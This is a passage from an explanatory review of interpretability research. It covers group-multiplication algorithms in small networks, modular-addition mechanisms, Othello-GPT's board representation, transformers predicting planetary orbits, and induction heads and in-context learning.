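Modular addition is an example of a group, roughly a set of things with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects form another group. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same result as some single shuffle, and a network can learn the table of these combinations just as it can learn an addition table.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed a single algorithm for all groups. It comes from representation theory, the branch of mathematics that represents each element of a group as a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. To combine a and b, the network would multiply their matrices, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The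 total is largest when c is correct, because the three matrices then cancel out.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the cosine in the formula Nanda and colleagues found. The proposal would therefore have made the trigonometric algorithm a special case of a much more general one. It would also have supported the rediscovery view, since a mathematician would probably use representation theory.

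In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same network design on shuffles of five and six objects, but came to a different conclusion. They found that the networks sort shuffles into cosets. A coset here is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as the 24 shuffles of five objects that move whatever is in place 5 to place 1.

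Suppose the network has to work out whether two shuffles in a row will move a particular object to place 1. The answer depends only on i, the place where the first shuffle puts the object, and j, the place from which the second shuffle fills place 1. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers. One is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j. The other depends on i in the same way but has the opposite sign, so the total is zero only when i = j. The neuron passes on only positive totals, so it also outputs zero when the total is negative, and the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

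Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks trained on shuffles of five objects. Removing the neurons whose activity did not cluster by coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of all of a neuron's inputs made no difference, as the account predicts, but reversing only the input from one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to zero. In their most telling test, they replaced the neurons' usual function with the absolute value. This should help a network that relies on distinguishing zero from other values, because the absolute value is zero only for a match. The average loss fell from two millionths to less than a trillionth, an improvement that the representation-theory account gives no reason to expect.

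Stander and colleagues found no matrices in the weights except the trivial one that records whether a shuffle is odd or even, and no evidence that the networks multiplied any others. Chughtai and colleagues had relied partly on a correlation between the networks' scores and the matrices' diagonal totals, but Stander and colleagues proved that a network that only counts the cosets shared by its answer and a candidate would show the same kind of correlation. Their experiments make the coset account better supported than the matrix account.

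People can misidentify the mathematics in a network when an elegant, general theory fits most of the evidence. Here, researchers had to deliberately try to break the mechanism before they found that a less general theory fitted better.

### One algorithm at a higher level

Researchers had by then described different methods for different groups, and even for addition alone, which made universality look doubtful. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these methods are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

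The exact Chinese remainder theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91, which is 7 × 13. If a total modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two cosets share only one number. A wave can also narrow the answer to a coset. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it groups numbers by their remainder when divided by 6.

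Modulus 67 has no such exact cosets, because 67 is prime. But the same wave still has nearly the same value at numbers 6 apart. McCracken and colleagues use "approximate coset" to mean a set of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value. In their account, each neuron responds when the inputs fall in approximate cosets matched to its wave, and then raises the scores of a corresponding set of answers. When a network uses several frequencies, only the right answer gets strong support from all of them.

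They had first expected to find the exact theorem in networks trained on composite moduli. The networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one of these along with several that don't, and the neurons behaved much the same way in both cases.

They also worked out how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies picked at random and gives them equal weight, the right answer's score is m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other answer by more than δm provided that

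m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of a tenth of the maximum score, four frequencies are enough at n = 113, and twelve are enough at n = 1,000,000. In the clock, pizza and plain feed-forward networks that they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They could also replace the neurons of feed-forward networks up to four layers deep with combinations of ideal waves and keep 100% test accuracy.

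The weak point of this unification is that its criterion is easy to meet. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem adds little to the observation that the neurons are waves. The logarithmic count also fails for a network with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors, which uses about n/2 frequencies. They say they don't know why adding another hidden layer or learned input vectors lowers the number. They extend the claim to shuffles because exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, but they rely on Stander and colleagues' results to do so, and they conjecture that the same will hold for other groups.

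Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, challenged the distinction between clock and pizza more directly. They examined what enters the neurons at a single frequency in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and pizza networks, all the pairs (a, b) lay on a flat disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle produces. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance. They found the same pattern in hundreds of networks that they trained themselves, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

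A network that received a and b side by side, without adding their vectors first, had a different shape at this stage, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate. But the disc is a flattened torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality might mean networks learn either one common shape or a flattened version of it.

Their finding concerns the input to the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores and how they depend on the inputs. Two networks can be nearly alike at one of these points and quite different at the other, so the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 still needs an explanation. It is unclear how much of the multiplying happens before the neurons and how much happens in them, but this doesn't really cast doubt on the formula that Nanda and colleagues reported for the final scores.

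In at least one kind of network, the multiplying does seem to happen earlier. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model was shown two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

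With one fixed image per letter, the model grokked the task, using four main frequencies. In the attention layer the waves for a and b were still separate, but by the input to the neurons, products of the two had mostly replaced the single waves, combined as the angle-addition identities require. The clock algorithm adds this way, and here it appeared at the stage where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found only discs and tori. With 256 images per letter, the model seemed to compute the sum in the earlier part of the denoising and refine the letter's appearance in the rest.

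Drawing a picture is very different from choosing an answer from a list, so finding the same trigonometry again extends the agreement between networks considerably. But the new network is also a transformer, and its task still has the symmetry of a circle, which would explain the agreement if the structure of the task determines the algorithm.

### What counts as the same

Nobody can write out the full algorithm of a large model, so researchers often compare models' representations instead. The best-known claim about these representations is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that capable networks, including those trained on different kinds of data, converge on a shared way of representing the world. To test this, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as images for one and their captions for the other, and check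 whether inputs that are close together in one model match inputs that are close together in the other. McCracken and colleagues cite this work as evidence that vision and language models become more alike as they grow.

This is less direct evidence on the rediscovery view than agreement between algorithms would be, because two networks can arrange items similarly and still compute with them differently. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared both put the numbers on circles, so comparing only the circles would have shown them to be similar regardless of what they computed from those circles. Agreement could also come from the data. Photographs and captions describe the same world, so models that capture which things in it resemble each other will arrange them in similar ways.

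Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use similarity between representations more carefully, to test whether two models solve a task by the same method without identifying the method. They find and alter the parts of each model that don't matter for the task, producing versions that should still use the same method as the original. Then they test whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other model. The two models score near 1 if this comparison doesn't distinguish them, and near 0 if it always does.

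They first tried this on networks whose methods they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of their six programs sorted the list, and the other two counted. Networks built from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but 0.01 when compared with the counting networks.

Sun and Toneva then turned to language models and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Models from the GPT-2 family scored high against one another, averaging 0.73, as did models from the Pythia family, averaging 0.92. The average between families was 0.13. This fits earlier work by other researchers, who identified the circuits for this task and found them consistent within each family but different between the two.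 So on this one small language task, the method differed between families but varied little with model size. The test isn't fully independent of the earlier work, because it uses the known circuits to decide which parts of a model to alter. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also more similar to GPT-2 models than Sun and Toneva could explain.

Sun and Toneva also argue that the question has no answer until someone chooses a level of description, and that definitions of "the same algorithm" which avoid this choice lead to absurd results. In the arguments over addition, for example, no two networks match weight by weight, but all successful ones match trivially in what they compute, because they all add. McCracken and colleagues defend a level in between by analogy with programs, since people say two programs carry out the same search even if they use different data structures. But when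 they apply the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it does so and what carries it out, they place their universal algorithm at the level of what the system computes, where agreement is easiest to get.

Description length gives one way to judge whether a coarse, general description is useful. Such a description takes fewer bits to state but leaves more of each network unpredicted, so it is useful only if it predicts something that can't be predicted from the network's correct answers alone. The approximate remainder theorem does this to some extent, because it predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs as the modulus grows. It does not predict whether a network will be less confident about numbers that lie opposite each other on a circle. Predicting that requires knowing how the network combines its inputs, and the published accounts still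 disagree about this.

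## Board-game transformers and other learned world models

The networks that add numbers or combine shuffles only have to fill in a fixed table. In a board game, the state changes with every move, and there are far more possible games than a network could store. A network that learns to track the board from lists of moves alone has a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its data.

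Experiments with the board game Othello provide much better evidence of a clean representation in a network's world model than of a clean computation. The representation is clean if researchers can say simply where each fact about the board sits in the network's activity, and the computation is clean if a short procedure works out those facts and turns them into predictions.

### Reading and editing the board

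In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show who holds them.

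In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of this kind. It has eight layers and about 25 million weights. It received each game as a sequence of tokens, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and was trained only to predict the next move. The data included no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 lies next to B4. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal but nothing about how to win, unlike the chess networks that researchers have examined for signs of look-ahead.

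After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that did not open with C4, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Such probes can do some of the computing themselves, but on an untrained network they were wrong about 25% of the time, so training must have put most of the information in the trained network's activity.

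To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, which would otherwise have copied in information about the original board. Then they checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same network. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to detect black and white. Because the players alternate, a probe reading "black" from a network that stores "mine"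 would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do.

This discovery also made the board much easier to edit. To give a disc to the other player, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions by counting the legal moves that the network left out and the illegal moves that it included, based on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the original editing method and 0.10 with the added vector. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which is hard to explain by statistics learned from familiar positions.

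The computation of which squares are empty is also clean. A square stays full once someone has played there, so the network only needs information about which tokens have appeared. Attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions. The vectors they write for "played" point almost directly away from the probe's vectors for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite. After this step, a probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy.

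However, the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits are enough at this stage, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move when few are left. Editing the internal board still changes the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler circuits.

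In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post about the same work, Nanda took the result as evidence that the network had learned to model the process behind the data. He also thought that a world model implies a modular network, in which many early circuits together compute one representation of the board and many later circuits each use it. This does not establish what either set of circuits looks like.

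### How the network computes the board

Another team tried to reverse-engineer those circuits in 2024. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, one of its working notes, traces a single rule through the first layers. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are both full, the network shifts its estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. These four squares run inwards from the edge, and a disc on A4 often captures B4 and C4 by trapping them between it and another of the player's discs on D4.

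The rule is only a heuristic, because the disc on A4 may have captured along another line, and B4 or C4 can then still belong to the opponent. When that happens, the network gets the board wrong at first, and later layers correct the mistake. The team supposed that the network computes the whole board by adding up many small rules like this one.

They found something similar in the part of the network that turns the board into legal moves. A move is legal if the board has an empty square, then a run of opposing discs, then one of the player's own discs. There are 1,036 such patterns, counting every square, direction and length of run. The team looked for neurons that are active only when certain patterns are present. They scored the neurons by F1, which reaches 1 only if a neuron never misses its patterns and never gives a false alarm. Neurons in just three of the layers matched 75.2% of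 the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. The share rose to 90.6% when the team counted all neurons with an F1 above 0.9.

Ablations showed that each of these neurons has a small effect on the output. In the middle layers, removing a pattern neuron reduced the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, removing one increased the probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves. The team's explanation is that the last layer evens out the predictions because every legal move was equally likely in the training games. They also found neurons that respond mostly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

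Their best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm. If they are right, the network has a long version of a rule that can be stated briefly. The rule behind all 1,036 patterns fits in a sentence of about 130 characters, or roughly 1,000 bits. Listing every square in every pattern, with its state, takes about 35,000 bits.

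This is awkward for the task-structure view, because Othello's rules are short enough to program in a page or less. But one reader of the 2024 work replied that a transformer may be unable to run anything like that program.

The obvious way to track the board is to take the board after the previous move and apply the latest move to it. But in a transformer, each layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. Suppose the board is complete after the sixth layer. At move 20, the seventh layer is the first that can read the finished board from move 19, but the sixth layer must already have finished the board for move 20. The network therefore has to work with partly computed boards, and a probable answer based on local clues may be the most useful kind to have partway through. Nanda and colleagues similarly point out that updating the board one move at a time would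 take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60.

The same reader doubted that general rules would save much even where the network could use them. A transformer can't apply one rule to every square in a loop, as an ordinary program can, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each square. Those copies might not take up less of the network than rules tailored to each square.

This is a good defence of the network's efficiency, since a network can't use a short solution that it can't implement, but it doesn't fully explain why the network is hard to describe. If each pattern had exactly one neuron, the sentence about patterns would describe every neuron. But Othello-GPT's neurons respond to various groups of patterns, some track the move number, and some cancel the errors of others, so a full description has to cover many of them individually.

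In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such descriptions automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees, but dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

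They also tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. They removed the neurons that matched one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and measured the probability of the move that this pattern makes legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the diagonal made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference supports the trees. But the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in over 90% of the positions where the diagonal made it legal, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

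One of these may be in the attention layers. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves at which the disc changed colour. The network could then average partly computed boards from roughly the last ten moves, which would correct some of the errors. When Maar kept only the information that this account requires, the attention layers' output still gave the same colour for 81.8% of discs. He calls the account a rough approximation of what the layers do, but it is more like a general procedure than the A4 rule is, because the same kind of copying is used for the whole board.

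Maar had less success with the neurons that flip captured discs. He had seen neurons that seemed to follow simple rules, such as one that responds to captures along the diagonal ending at C2. For each move, he neutralised every neuron except those for the relevant rules. The network flipped discs no more accurately than when he neutralised all the neurons, except in later layers, where he left many neurons alone because they fit his definition of a relevant neuron. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that he tested a very specific set of rules and that his code may have contained a bug.

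Maar's result and those of Singh and colleagues are compatible, since they mostly concern different parts of the network. Readable rules are most common in the layers that choose legal moves, and Maar's test failed mainly in the layers that update the board. A group of neurons could also carry out a heuristic together that none of them carries out alone. So the case for a patchwork of heuristics is fairly good where the network chooses legal moves, but weaker where it computes which player owns each square.

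### The board in other models and other games

Researchers have found board representations in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers with a single layer and a single attention head can learn to play legal moves. According to Singh and colleagues, this work also found linear representations of the board in these small networks, and clearer ones in deeper networks.

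In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Versions pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than versions trained from scratch. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were much higher, between 2.8% and 6.2%.

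To get evidence that didn't depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard looked for linear maps that would turn one model's final-layer representations into another's. The maps fitted well, in some cases reaching 99% accuracy even when learned without matched pairs of positions. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The agreement between designs is impressive, but the final layer feeds directly into the prediction, and all the models were learning to predict the same legal moves. Some of the agreement may therefore come from predicting the same moves rather than from a shared representation of the board.

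Changing the game is a better way to find out what the representation depends on. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a captured line change colour.
- In DelFlank, captured discs disappear, and a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs.
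- In Iago, the rules are the same as in Othello, but each token stands for a different square.

The network had to infer from the moves which game was being played. All the networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues compared the probe vectors for the two games in each mixture. For Othello and NoMidFlip, the vectors were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For DelFlank, the similarity was 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation that aligned them. Editing the network's representation of the board in one game with the other game's vectors also worked nearly as well as using the game's own. So a network that learns two sets of rules seems to represent the board in the same format for both.

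The most striking result came from Iago, where the raw similarity was 0.03, as low as chance, but rose to 0.98 after a rotation. Random vectors reach about 0.68 after the best rotation, so that is the fair baseline. Chawla and colleagues then fed the network an ordinary Othello game and applied one fixed rotation to its activity at a single layer. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. It had therefore learned something about the structure of the game that doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which square.

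The board representation may also have internal structure. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate vectors, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead use one short vector for each square and one for each state, and combine them by multiplication, so "C4 is mine" and "F6 is mine" share the same "mine" vector. Their probe read the board with 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Edits based on it changed the predicted moves almost without error, and the original linear probes could be derived from it.

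These totals overstate the gain in compactness. A square's three states exclude one another, so two vectors per square are enough to tell them apart, which alone reduces 98,304 to 65,536. Only the rest of the saving comes from structure that the squares share. Lee and colleagues used 52 dimensions to represent 64 squares, which is a modest compression. The vectors for the squares do form a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible, so the network has learned some geometry from the moves alone.

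### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Some researchers use probes and edits to look for a world model inside the network, while others test for one through the network's behaviour. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York and reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied. The directions were nearly always valid, but the implied map included streets that don't exist.

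That test used the task the network had already learned, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied what a network carries over to a new task. They reasoned that any learner must generalize beyond the examples it has seen, and that how it does so reveals its assumptions. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits should learn about forces easily, because in Newton's theory forces determine the orbits.

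Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, and provided the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

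To find out what law the network was following instead, they trained it to predict the size of the force across thousands of solar systems, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them sensible. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In one of the five formulas, it was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

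The search returns a formula even when no simple one fits, which partly explains the odd formulas. The disagreement between samples is more informative, because a network that applied one law everywhere should have given similar results each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has piecemeal heuristics and no compact model. They connect this with heuristics that other researchers have reported in Othello-GPT and in language models doing arithmetic.

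In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. As with the number symbols in modular addition, nothing in the input showed which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. A linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network can't compute gravity without distances, which it can't compute without accurate positions.

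They therefore gave the network plain coordinates instead of tokens. This made small errors build up until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away, so they also added random noise to the positions during training to teach the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. The predictions were now better than those of the token-based version, but the network still didn't represent forces precisely.

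The network had learned something closer to the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When it was given the previous 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. So Liu and colleagues made a third change and limited the network to the last two positions. The R² then rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

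Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's equations. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · (Δt)²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a network that sees two positions can compute them directly. The acceleration is the only thing left to work out. With 100 positions, the network can fit a curve to the past and extend it, which is also more accurate over long stretches because it is less sensitive to noise.

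The reply shows that the original failure was avoidable, but it doesn't overturn the original conclusion. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test in which the network has to learn about forces from a few examples. Their simulated planets also all orbit the same sun, whereas the sun's mass varied between systems in the data of Vafa and colleagues. Two positions of a planet don't determine that mass, so a network that saw only two positions could not predict the third. This solution would therefore need some other change to work on the harder problem.

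The experiment is also a mixed result for the rediscovery view. An ellipse is a compact description, so the network with the long context did find something short and exact. But the network found Newton's description only after researchers had restricted its context so that little else would work. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Liu and colleagues supplied much less, but they still supplied some physics, the assumption that the future depends on the immediate past.

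### Whether new tasks make use of the board

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello, where the results seem to conflict with the evidence from probes. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, then gave each network 100 small new tasks. Each task assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1 and gave the network 100 examples. Since different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for all of those sequences. It should not systematically give the same answer for different boards.

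The table shows how well each type of network met these two requirements. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative one. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran the tasks on networks that had not been trained on any games.

| Type of network | Same board, same answer: no games | Same board, same answer: after games | Different boards kept apart: no games | Different boards kept apart: after games |
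|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made four of the five types of network, all but the transformer, better at treating the same board alike, but it made all five worse at keeping different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, since different boards can allow the same moves and a network doesn't have to distinguish them to predict those moves correctly. Consistent with this, all the networks were more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves.

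A simpler task, tracking an agent that moves left and right along a line of five positions, provides some support for the argument about what transformers can compute. The LSTM, an older design that carries a running state from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the two requirements. The transformer, which can't feed its finished state back into its own computation, scored 0.48 and 0.68. But the LSTM had no such advantage in Othello, so the difference in design can't be the whole explanation.

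Linear probes can read nearly every square of the board in Othello-GPT, yet a similar network makes poor use of the board here. Both results can hold because the board can be present in a network's activity without being the feature the network learns to use for a new task. Training a linear probe is also a small new task, but the conditions are much easier. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can only use what is already there, and the probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training examples. Vafa and colleagues used 100 examples and let training change the whole network, which could then pick up on any feature that happened to fit the labels.

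The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT's world model, its internal representation of the board, affects the moves it predicts. But this model is narrower than a theory of the game. The network appears to build much of it from local rules, which can be messier than the board they produce, and its accuracy matters only as far as it affects the prediction of legal moves. People value Newton's law partly because it applies to falling objects and tides as well as orbits. A world model would need some of that generality to support the rediscovery view, and being able to read and edit the board doesn't show that it has any.

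## Networks that learn general methods: learning from context, updating beliefs and searching ahead

Learning from examples, revising a belief on new evidence and searching ahead for a good plan can help with almost any task, while Newton's law and the rules of Othello each apply to one subject. Learning and search are also the two methods that Sutton expects to scale without limit. If networks do these things by short procedures, those procedures come closer to a theory of intelligence than a formula for addition does.

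Researchers have found recognisable methods for learning from context, updating beliefs and searching ahead in trained networks. But a network can learn a general method from a narrow task. For example, a network trained only to fit lines to points may contain a clean learning rule just because line-fitting has one. It therefore matters whether a method appears in large models trained for other purposes, or only in small networks trained on the problem it solves.

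### Induction heads

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can often translate the next English word.

The best-understood mechanism behind it is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose that token B follows token A somewhere in a text, and that A later appears again:

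1. At B, the earlier head looks one position back and adds a mark to B's residual stream, meaning "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head searches the earlier positions for that mark and finds it at B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

The mechanism needs two layers, because the mark has to exist before the induction head can look for it. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The rule can be stated in one sentence, whereas a table of which token tends to follow which would have to cover about 4.3 billion pairs for the 65,536-token vocabulary of the models in the study.

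The rule can also make a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after its induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. Their proposal also covers looser versions of the mechanism, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

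Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference in loss jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. (A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric average.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

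To test whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues also changed the model design. They let each head score a position by a blend of its token and the one before, which allows a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. In small models without neurons, ablations indicated that induction heads produced nearly all the in-context learning.

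Their evidence about large models is weaker. They had no ablations for the full-scale models and at most 15 saved copies of each, which makes it hard to show that two sudden changes coincide. They did find a few striking heads in the 13-billion-weight model that copy repeated random sequences, as induction heads should, but also do more abstract things.

One of them helps to translate between English, French and German. Another deals with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

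Such examples make the proposal plausible, but a few selected heads can't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence on this point strong and causal for small attention-only models, and correlational for large ones. The main rival explanation they name is that the jump may mark when layers learn to build on each other's results, and other multi-layer mechanisms could form at the same time.

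The way an induction head forms can also be described briefly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task with a modified transformer. They proved that training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional space, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's appearance. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

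But even literal copying has more than one implementation. Olsson and colleagues found signs that GPT-2 uses positions instead of marks. In this method, one head finds the earlier A and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the next position.

### Which heads matter in larger models

Later work gives stronger evidence that induction heads exist than that they are important. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it covers. Removing a model's best induction head reduced its ability to copy from context, but removing the neurons in the same layer reduced it about as much or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the neurons.

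*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) is the most direct challenge. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers extract one by averaging the output of certain heads over many prompts that contain examples of the task. They can then add the vector to the model's activity as it processes a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. In most of the 12 models, adding the vector restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

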